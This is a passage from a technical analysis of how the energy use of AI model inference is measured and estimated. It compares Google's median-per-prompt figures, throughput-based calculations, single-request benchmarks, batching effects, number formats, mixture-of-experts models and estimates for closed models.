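The factor of 1.72 offsets part of the savings from batching. In the earlier example, a 300-token answer from a dense 70-billion-parameter model took 2.75 Wh of GPU energy when served alone, or about 0.42 Wh on a full server if batching cuts energy by the average factor of 6.6. Multiplying 0.42 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.72 Wh, so the single-request figure would be 3.8 times the production figure instead of 6.6 times. This calculation is rough because the factor of 1.72 comes from Google's machines and the other figures come from a server with H100s.

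Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, meant to resemble a benchmark, that counted only active accelerators in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. It was 0.10 Wh, so the full figure is 2.4 times as high. The extra equipment accounts for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of 1.4 is the difference between those lowest-energy data centres and the average one, which the researchers attribute to how fully the accelerators are used.

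### A median of models

Google's reported median is the average energy per prompt of one model, not the energy of the middle prompt. To choose that model, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models from lowest to highest average energy per prompt and found the one that handled the prompt halfway through the ranking.

A hypothetical service with three models shows the effect:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
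|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.24 Wh |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 Wh |
| Large, with reasoning | 10% | 4 Wh |

The median prompt went to the small model and used 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.69 Wh, almost three times as much. If the large model's energy use doubled, the median would stay the same.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they have many tokens or because they go to models with few users. These prompts pull up the mean and make it unstable over time. The median is therefore a good measure of a typical prompt, but calculating total energy requires multiplying the number of prompts by the mean.

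The method also makes the trend harder to interpret. The researchers report that the median fell 33-fold in a year. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. Their figures imply about 7.9 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024. If Google moved most prompts to a smaller model during that year, the median would have dropped sharply even if every other model used as much energy as before.

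### What Google did not publish

Google did not report prompt or answer lengths, each model's share of traffic, or the mean energy per query. Without the lengths, nobody outside the company can calculate energy per token or compare the result with a benchmark. Llopis-Garcia (2026) raises this problem in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, noting that companies that want to include AI in their own emissions reports cannot apply a median for one product to another model or region.

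Multiplying a typical energy figure by the number of prompts can greatly underestimate total electricity use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a university with 20,000 students and found that this method would miss about 70% of the electricity, an underestimate by a factor of 3.4. This was because the most energy-intensive 10% of requests used about 60% of the total, and because user prompts often triggered further model and tool calls that the user never saw. In a 2030 scenario with many agents, the factor rose to about 15.

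Those factors are less certain than they look. Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of tasks for illustration instead of measuring it, and elsewhere in the paper they put the error at between two and six times. The direction of the error is much more certain, because a few long requests will raise the mean above the median under almost any realistic mix.

Joshi (2026), in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, points to the company's total electricity use, which rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, and considers generative AI almost certainly the cause. Median Gemini prompts could hardly account for that much:

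12 TWh ÷ 0.24 Wh = 50 trillion prompts a year, or 137 billion a day

Oviedo and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 2.5 billion queries a day. If AI did cause most of the increase in Google's energy use, the increase must have come mainly from training, longer requests, other products or cloud customers. The total neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 0.24 Wh per query, but it shows that such a figure may describe only a small part of a company's energy use.

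Google's estimate of water use per prompt has a similar gap. It covers cooling at the data centre, but critics quoted in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) object that it leaves out the water used by power plants.

### Other companies' figures

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain which equipment this covers, how long the query is, or whether "average" is a mean. Oviedo and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had measured or estimated the figure. Mistral, a French AI company, published the carbon emissions and water use of a 400-token answer in July 2025, but did not give the prompt length.

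Little has changed since then. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. Llopis-Garcia found that no major provider publishes inference energy per token. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document the energy consumption of general-purpose models for regulators, but not for customers, and Llopis-Garcia reads the rule as mainly concerning training.

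In October 2026 Berget AI, a smaller Swedish provider, went further and began showing customers the emissions of each request. According to its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), a typical request to Kimi K3 emits about 0.4 g of CO₂ in Sweden and 3.2 g in Texas on identical hardware. If generating electricity in Texas emits about 400 g of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, the request uses about 8 Wh, more than 30 times Google's median. Kimi K3 is a very large model, and a "typical" request may include a long prompt, so Berget AI's and Google's figures probably describe very different work.

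For its CLEER project, Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, tested more than 20 open models with varied batch sizes, hardware and serving setups. It then used the results to estimate the energy use of closed models that perform similarly. The company reports that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model.

CLEER's estimates for Gemini start from Google's own accelerator energy, so they can't be used to check Google's figure independently. For other closed models, estimates depend heavily on the assumed model size. Llopis-Garcia compared published energy-per-query figures with estimates based on ML.ENERGY's measurements. The published figures were 2.4 to 7.2 times the estimates if the model was assumed to be medium-sized, but only 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimates if it was assumed to be one of the largest.

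### Calculating energy from throughput

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, calculated energy per query from published speeds:

energy per query (Wh) = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ throughput (tokens per second)

Dividing output tokens by throughput gives the query's share of the server's time. Multiplying that time in seconds by power in kilowatts gives energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts it to watt-hours. Batching affects the result by changing throughput, which is the total for all requests in progress.

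The researchers assume that a busy server draws about 70% of its maximum power, which is 7.14 kW for a DGX H100. For 300 output tokens, a PUE of 1.2 and an illustrative throughput of 2,300 tokens per second:

share of server time: 300 ÷ 2,300 = 0.130 s

server energy: 7.14 kW × 0.130 s = 0.93 kJ

with the building: 0.93 × 1.2 ÷ 3.6 = 0.31 Wh

They repeated the calculation 10,000 times per model with different answer lengths, power levels and PUEs. They took throughput from benchmarks of fully loaded servers running TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, with 8-bit weights. For three models with more than 200 billion weights, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh.

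The researchers cite Google's 0.24 Wh and Altman's 0.34 Wh as support because both fall in that range. This is weak evidence, since the range spans a factor of almost four and neither company said which models or answer lengths its figure describes. The figures also cover different things, because Google's includes idle machines and the 0.31 Wh figure does not.

To estimate the energy of a whole fleet, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by a further 1.31:

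1.08 for uneven demand × 1.10 for the network × 1.10 for spare servers = 1.31

This raises the figure from 0.31 Wh to 0.41 Wh. The factor of 1.08 comes from assuming that load varies between 50% and 100% over the day and averages 75%. A server would then do 75% of its maximum work while using 81% of its maximum energy, which is 1.08 times as much energy per unit of work as at full load.

Real services can have much more uneven traffic. In the Azure data that Stojkovic and colleagues examined, average load was 59% of the peak for conversation and 36% for coding. With those values, the same calculation gives 1.17 for conversation and 1.42 for coding, instead of 1.08. Even these may be too low, because the method assumes power falls in proportion to load, whereas a GPU's power falls more slowly than its batch size. Garland and Heneghan, who reuse the 1.31, describe its allowances for demand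 and spare servers as illustrative assumptions.

In the same study, Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each, including the fleet factor. Without that factor, the mean is 0.56 Wh per query, 1.8 times the median of 0.31 Wh, mainly because some answers are much longer than 300 tokens.

### Long answers and long prompts

For reasoning models and agents, Oviedo and colleagues assume a median of 5,000 output tokens and calculate a median of 3.91 Wh per query, with the middle half of values between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. If 10% of one billion queries were this long, the total energy for all one billion would rise from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh, and the long queries would use about 60% of that total.

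The 3.91 Wh is probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had no benchmarks beyond about 4,000 output tokens and held throughput constant for longer answers. In their benchmarks with 128-token prompts, the throughput of Llama 3.1 405B had already fallen from 4,572 tokens per second for 2,048-token answers to 2,911 for 4,096-token answers. Yang and Armour also found that late tokens in very long answers took more energy than early ones.

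The main calculation also fixes the prompt at 500 tokens. The benchmark data for Llama 3.1 70B show how much longer prompts matter. The last column divides 7.14 kW by the throughput:

| Prompt | Answer | Tokens generated per second | Server energy per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 14,630 | 0.49 J |
| 5,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,400 | 3.0 J |
| 20,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,569 | 4.6 J |

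Generating a token takes more than nine times as much energy with a 20,000-token prompt as with a 500-token prompt. Coding agents often send even longer prompts, although prefix caching would remove much of the prefill. The 0.31 Wh estimate is therefore for short chat questions. Oviedo and colleagues warn that prefill energy would be substantially higher for prompts of around 100,000 tokens.

### Do other figures overstate energy by 4 to 20 times?

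Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates and measurements from small or unoptimized deployments overstate energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20. They compare their results with AI Energy Score's measurement for Llama 3.1 70B, two estimates by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries, who put an average ChatGPT query at about 3 Wh.

| Source and model | Earlier figure | Oviedo and colleagues | Ratio |
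|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 3.6 |
| De Vries, ChatGPT | 2.9 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 9.4 |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
| IEA, Mixtral 8×22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 |

Both ends of the range come from the IEA's estimates, so each compares one calculation with another. The low end also depends on a slow benchmark for DeepSeek-R1. Oviedo and colleagues use speeds of at most 1,300 tokens per second on ten H100s, while DeepSeek's own traffic figures imply about 8,600 on an eight-GPU server. At that higher speed and 7.14 kW, the formula from Oviedo and colleagues gives 0.08 Wh instead of 0.63 Wh, and the ratio rises from 3.6 to 27.

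Batching is not the only cause of the gap between de Vries's figure and the newer ones. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Epoch AI attributes the tenfold difference to more efficient models and hardware, and to an excessive token count in the older estimate. Oviedo and colleagues instead emphasize the lack of batching and of an efficient serving program. If Epoch AI is right, part of the factor of 9.4 reflects progress since 2023 rather than an error in the original estimate. Google's reported 33-fold improvement supports this explanation, since it implies that the median Gemini prompt still used more than twice de Vries's figure in May 2024.

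AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit weights. Oviedo and colleagues divided this by 1.7, the average speedup NVIDIA reports for 8-bit weights, to get 1.01 Wh. They calculated their own figure, 0.09 Wh, from throughput rather than measuring it.

Several differences besides batch size affect the ratio of 11:

- **Software.** AI Energy Score uses Transformers, while the throughput data come from TensorRT-LLM. Some of the gap would remain if both ran one request at a time.
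- **Precision.** The factor of 1.7 is an average speedup and may not apply to the energy of a single request. Without the adjustment, the ratio would be 19.
- **Boundary.** The 1.01 Wh covers GPUs only, while the 0.09 Wh covers the whole server and the building. Applying AI Energy Score's own suggested additions to the 1.01 Wh would raise it to 1.58 Wh and the ratio to about 17.
- **Answer length.** The 0.09 Wh assumes a median of 300 tokens, but AI Energy Score's published procedure gives no answer length.

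The missing answer length could matter a lot. The Llama score is more than 30 times that of QwQ-32B-Preview, although Llama has only about twice as many weights. If its answers were ten tokens long, as in the project's early run files, Llama would have used 619 J per token, compared with 33 J for a similar model in Yang and Armour's single-request test. Either the answers were much longer than ten tokens or the model ran very inefficiently across several GPUs.

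Measurements of the same model on busier servers also give different ratios. Elsworth and colleagues plot two measured results for Llama 3.1 70B, at about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.72 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt, which differ by a factor of 6. Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), who made over 32,500 measurements with vLLM, found 0.08 Wh for a 300-token answer with 16-bit weights. The 1.72 Wh result is about 22 times as high. It is 43 times as high as ML.ENERGY's newer result, also with 16-bit weights, of 0.04 Wh for an average answer of 361 tokens.

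Oviedo and colleagues adjusted Caravaca and colleagues' figure to 8-bit weights but left ML.ENERGY's at 0.04 Wh because they assumed that four GPUs with 16-bit weights are equivalent to eight with 8-bit weights. ML.ENERGY's figure is already less than half of their own estimate of 0.09 Wh, partly because their estimate has a wider boundary.

All these comparisons support the claim that AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh is far too high for a short chat answer from a busy server running the same model. They don't show how much of the gap is due to batching, because the software and probably the answer length also changed. Neither changed in the controlled test that gave the factor of 6.6.

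## Whether single-request results can rank models or be corrected

A single-request result usually overestimates energy use on a busy server, but it would still be useful if batching reduced every model's energy use by about the same factor. A buyer could then divide every result by that factor, or ignore the absolute values and use only the ranking.

### The case for testing one request at a time

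Single-request tests take little time and energy. Yang and Armour measured each configuration for 256 seconds, and the dense 70-billion-parameter model used about 0.23 kWh of GPU energy in that time. Their whole study used 1.34 MWh. The results also depend little on the task, since each configuration used nearly the same energy per token for mathematics and programming.

Single-request benchmarks also have fewer settings to argue about. A serving program's batch limit, cache and scheduler can each favour one model over another.

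Hugging Face wants AI Energy Score to help developers and users choose efficient models, and suggests that companies use the results as a purchasing criterion. For these purposes, how the models rank matters more than the exact watt-hours measured for each.

Chung and colleagues object that a batch size of 1 underuses the GPU, which inflates the energy figures and makes them unrepresentative. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as estimates of production energy, but the models would still rank in the same order if the inflation were similar for all of them.

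### Why a single correction factor fails

The inflation is not similar for every model. In Yang and Armour's test, the reduction from batching ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 times, around an average of 6.6. Suppose that two models each use 20 J per token with one request in progress, and that their true reduction factors are at opposite ends of this range:

| | Model with a factor of 2.9 | Model with a factor of 18.5 |
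|---|---|---|
| One request | 20 J | 20 J |
| Estimate, dividing by 6.6 | 3.0 J | 3.0 J |
| True value at full load | 6.9 J | 1.1 J |

The estimate is too low by a factor of 2.3 for the first model and too high by a factor of 2.8 for the second. It also does not show the sixfold difference between them.

Stricter test rules would not remove this spread, because all the results already came from the same server, serving program and two sets of questions. Tests on other hardware give further values. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B was 11.8 times as energy-efficient on a B200 with 64 requests as with one.

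Part of the spread comes from the workload. When a server handles one request at a time, energy per token hardly changes between tasks. At full load, it depends on how many requests fit in memory, and so on their length. To correct a single-request result accurately, one would need to know the service's request lengths and usual batch size, as well as the model and the hardware.

A tester could avoid the problem by measuring each model at several batch sizes, such as 1, 8, 32 and 128, and publishing all the results. This would take only a few more runs per model, and operators could use the result for the batch size closest to their own.

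### When models change places

Dividing all the results by one number leaves their order unchanged, so it can't repair a wrong ranking. Suppose that model A uses more energy than model B when each handles one request. On a full server,

energy ratio (A ÷ B) = single-request ratio × (B's reduction factor ÷ A's reduction factor)

If model A uses more energy than model B on single requests, batching reverses their order when the factor by which it reduces A's energy use, divided by the factor for B, exceeds the ratio of A's single-request energy use to B's. On AI Energy Score's December 2025 leaderboard, Gemma-3-4b-pt used 20% more energy than Phi-4. The two would tie if batching reduced Gemma's energy use by a factor 1.2 times as large as Phi-4's.

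Larger differences between models' single-request results are more likely to persist under batching, but they can still reverse. In Yang and Armour's test, the largest reduction factor was 6.4 times the smallest, while single-request energy per token varied 3.4-fold. Batching could therefore have changed the order of any two models in the test, depending on which had the larger reduction factors. Yang and Armour did not calculate how closely the rankings with and without batching matched.

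In the ML.ENERGY benchmark's measurements, the larger of two Phi-3 models could use less energy than the smaller one in big batches because it had a smaller KV cache.

### Number formats

Developers often publish a model in two versions, one in BF16, which takes two bytes per weight, and one in FP8, which takes one. Chung and colleagues compared such versions at equal batch sizes:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Range for FP8 | Median for FP8 |
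|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | 13% to 56% more | 30% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no change | 11% less |

For Qwen 3 235B A22B on eight H100s, BF16 used less energy than FP8 at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but more at batch sizes of 32 and above.

With FP8, the GPU also has to convert numbers to the smaller format and rescale the results. This extra work takes more energy than the format saves in a small batch, but in a large batch the GPU benefits from faster arithmetic in FP8.

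Speed does not reliably predict which version uses less energy. In batches of 17 to 64, FP8 was faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only six.

These tests started at a batch size of 8, so the result for a single request is uncertain. Reading the weights takes up more of each step when there is little other work, which should help FP8. But the saving can be very small. The 22 billion active weights of Qwen 3 235B A22B take up 44 GB in BF16, which eight H100s can read in 1.6 ms. FP8 would save at most 0.8 ms per token, and delays from the extra operations could easily cancel that out.

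At full load, FP8 used less energy in 27 of the 28 pairs that Yang and Armour compared, with an average saving of 27% and almost no change in test scores. This saving is larger than the 11% that Chung and colleagues found, possibly because Yang and Armour let the server choose the batch size. Smaller weights leave more memory for requests, which allows larger batches, and a comparison at equal batch sizes excludes that benefit.

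AI Energy Score runs its text-generation models in FP16, which avoids a misleading comparison between formats but leaves out any energy a provider would save by serving a model in FP8. The *AI Energy Benchmarks* page on PyPI, however, recommends testing quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits, by loading them directly instead of using a serving program. A developer who followed that advice with a small batch could reject a quantized version that would save energy in production.

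The same results suggest that Oviedo and colleagues' factor of 1.7 for 8-bit weights is too large for a single-request figure.

### Mixture-of-experts models

MoE models could also change places with dense models, because a single request reads only a few experts and a large batch reads most of them. Take two hypothetical models with two bytes per weight:

- The dense model has 8 billion weights, or 16 GB.
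- The MoE model has 30 billion weights, or 60 GB. Every token uses 2 billion of them (4 GB), and the other 28 billion (56 GB) belong to experts. Each layer has 128 experts, and each token uses eight.

If tokens spread evenly over the experts, a batch of b requests uses this share of them:

share of experts used = 1 − (1 − 8 ÷ 128)^b

The weights that the GPU reads per step, divided by the number of requests, are then:

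| Batch size | Share of experts used | Dense model, per token | MoE model, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 8 | 40% | 2.0 GB | 3.3 GB |
| 32 | 87% | 0.50 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 128 | Nearly 100% | 0.13 GB | 0.47 GB |

With one request, the MoE model reads less than half as much as the dense model. It already reads more with four requests, and with 128 it reads almost four times as much.

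The order could reverse again in very large batches, where arithmetic limits the speed, because the MoE model needs less than half as many operations per token. On an H100, ignoring caches, the two models would be equally fast at about 1,100 requests per batch, and the MoE model would be faster in larger batches. But its weights leave only 20 GB of an 80 GB GPU free, so a batch that large would probably need more GPUs.

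Weights account for only part of the energy, and real tokens don't spread evenly over the experts, so the example shows that a reversal can happen but not how often. Direct measurements are scarce. In Yang and Armour's single-request test, energy per token rose with the number of active parameters, as the first row of the table suggests. At full load, the number of active parameters correlated only weakly with energy per answer, which also depends on the length of each model's answers.

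Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models on B200s, each in its most efficient configuration. The MoE model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-weight model. The MoE model with 235 billion weights, only 22 billion of them active, used more than the dense model because it needed more GPUs. The number of active weights is therefore an unreliable guide to energy use, but batching didn't cause this reversal, because the largest model would need several GPUs even for a single request.

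### Do rankings survive a change of hardware?

The best evidence that rankings are stable comes from comparisons across hardware. Yang and Armour ran the same 47 configurations on four platforms and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The rankings on the other three platforms each had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on the RTX PRO 6000, even though absolute energy ranged from about half to more than twice as much.

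A buyer can therefore use a full-load ranking from one of these machines to choose a model for another machine. But all the tests ran at full load, so they don't show that models would rank the same with one request as with hundreds.

The correlation also arises partly because models that write long answers do so on any hardware. Yang and Armour ranked the energy of whole answers, and the number of generated tokens explained 60% to 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

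Answer length doesn't depend on batch size, so a single-request ranking would be more reliable if the test let each answer run to its natural end. A cap of ten tokens, as in AI Energy Score's early run files, removes most of the differences in length. The ranking then depends mainly on prefill and the energy of a few tokens, and batching changes the energy per token more than it changes the other factors.

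Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that rankings stay stable as the batch grows. This is plausible for models that differ greatly in size or answer length. But the results for number formats and the Phi-3 models show that rankings can change in close comparisons, which buyers often have to make.

### When a batch size of 1 is realistic

A single-request test usually suits a model running on a personal computer, although a coding agent that starts several subtasks at once can make the batch larger.

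For local use, the measurement should cover the whole computer. On the GB10 desktop system, Yang and Armour found that the complete chip package used 1.69 times as much energy as its GPU alone. The CPU cores accounted for 10% of the package's energy, and memory and other components for 31%. It makes sense to subtract the computer's idle power if it would have been on anyway, but not if someone leaves it on only to run the model.

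Personal computers also often have too little GPU memory for a large model. A serving program can keep some of the weights in main memory, but this slows every step. Yang and Armour tested two large Qwen models with this setup on a GH200. The runs took 7 to 19 times as long, and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token, as Yang and Armour expected for models with the same number of active parameters that fit in GPU memory. The slowdown and extra energy use could be quite different on a home computer, because these runs handled many requests at once and the GH200 has an unusually fast link to main memory.

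### Comparing local and cloud hardware

Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied whether models on local devices could take over work from the cloud. They tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of hardware, mostly with one request at a time. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), an article from the Stanford group behind the study, defines the main measure as

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power during inference

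The measure divides by power, not energy, so it ignores how long an answer takes. Suppose that a laptop and a server GPU both answer 80% of questions correctly:

| | Laptop | Server GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 50 W | 300 W |
| Time per answer | 60 s | 5 s |
| Intelligence per watt | 1.6% per watt | 0.27% per watt |
| Energy per answer | 3,000 J | 1,500 J |

The laptop's score is six times as high, but it uses twice as much energy per answer.

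Batching makes the problem worse. In Yang and Armour's test, a full server drew 1.5 times as much power as a server with one request but used far less energy per token. At the same accuracy, the full server's intelligence per watt would be a third lower. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which is better for comparing the energy used to answer a question.

They call a batch size of 1 conservative for cloud hardware because it leaves out the cloud's savings from batching. If a local device used as much energy per answer as a B200 when each ran a single request, it would still use 11.8 times as much as a B200 running 64 requests at once. Multiplying the cloud figure by Google's overhead factor of 1.72, and adding no overhead to the local figure, reduces the ratio to about 7.

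Single-request results can therefore show how efficient a local device is for one user, and how it compares with a cloud GPU serving only one user. But they can't show whether moving a request from a busy cloud service to a laptop would save energy.

### Estimating the energy of closed models

Outsiders cannot directly measure the energy use of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026, estimates it from tests of open models. *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Saporiti, 2026) names Sasha Luccioni, co-leader of AI Energy Score, as one of Sustainable AI Group's founders.

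CLEER doesn't apply a correction factor to AI Energy Score's results. The researchers ran new tests under conditions closer to production:

1. They measured open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion weights in a range of serving setups. This took over 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens.
2. They matched each closed model with the open models closest to it in observed performance, which serve as proxies. According to Saporiti, the match relies on speeds that the developers publish.
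3. They used measured power curves to estimate the closed model's energy per token.
4. They expressed the result as a range.

The dashboard then applies these estimates to typical chat and agent sessions, and adds overhead for host servers, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution. Sustainable AI Group gives every model the same number of tokens, so the comparison leaves out differences in how much the models write. In Yang and Armour's tests, models that wrote a lot generated 6 to 14 times as many tokens as models that wrote little, even with the extremes excluded.

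Matching by speed is the hardest step to justify, because very different setups can give a user similar speeds. Yang and Armour's dense 70-billion-parameter model generated 97 tokens per second for one user, at 33 J per token. The more optimistic of the earlier calculations for a model of that size gives about 115 tokens per second for each of 32 users, at 1.1 J per token. The second figure is idealized, but it shows that speed is a poor guide to energy unless one also knows the batch size. Larger batches can also slow a provider's answers, which could make an efficient service look like a larger, less efficient model.

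CLEER's tests at many batch sizes can show how wide the range should be, but not which batch size a provider uses. To account for this, the researchers calibrate their estimates against the few figures that providers have published, so agreement with those figures is not an independent check on the estimates.

Gemini needs a separate method because Google runs it on its own TPU chips, and there is no accessible way to measure their energy use directly. The researchers adjust Google's published accelerator energy for Gemini's observed performance, the chips' published power and assumptions about deployment. They repeat the calculation with many different inputs to get a range, which accounts for uncertainty in the inputs but not for the possibility that the method itself is wrong.

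A stronger test would treat an open model as closed, estimate its energy from the other models' results, and compare the estimate with a measurement from a commercial service. Providers could help by publishing their own measurements. Boris Gamazaychikov, chief executive of Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap News that companies that disagree with the estimates should "prove it with some actual data". Sustainable AI Group says it would replace its estimates with trustworthy measurements.

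Until then, CLEER is better suited to identifying large differences than small ones. It estimates that the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold, and that the most capable versions in a company's range use nearly four times as much as the light ones on average. Those differences could remain even if the individual estimates had fairly large errors, but a 20% difference between two models could easily come from an error in the match.

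### What to publish with an energy figure

Yang and Armour recommend publishing test scores together with measured energy, the serving conditions and the limit on answer length. For others to compare or reuse an energy figure, its publisher needs to give more detail:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Average number of requests in progress | The batch limit is only a maximum, and the real batch can be much smaller. |
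| Speed for each user | Faster answers usually require smaller batches. |
| Prompt and answer lengths, and the share of the prompt served from cache | They determine the work per request and how many requests fit in memory. |
| Model version, number format, reasoning mode and answer limit | DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest mathematics score of four models with a 32K-token limit, and the highest with the largest limit tested. |
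| Type and number of GPUs, and the serving software | A software limitation can raise the energy of one version of a model. |
| Equipment and idle time included, and PUE | A GPU reading can leave out a large part of the total. |
| What the energy is divided by, and whether the result is a mean or a median | Cached tokens can make energy per token look tiny, and a median can't give a total. |
| Whether the figure is a measurement or an estimate | Estimates also need a range and an independent check. |

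Existing benchmarks and rules require only part of this. AI Energy Score's published procedure leaves out the answer length, MLPerf makes energy reporting optional, and the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires goes to regulators, not customers.

On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover about 1,400 respondents and sites of at least 1 MW, and that the agency will accept comments until 26 January 2027. The survey would replace estimates of data centres' electricity use with figures for each site. To calculate energy per request from a site's total, researchers would also need to know how many requests the site handled and how much of the electricity went to training and other work.
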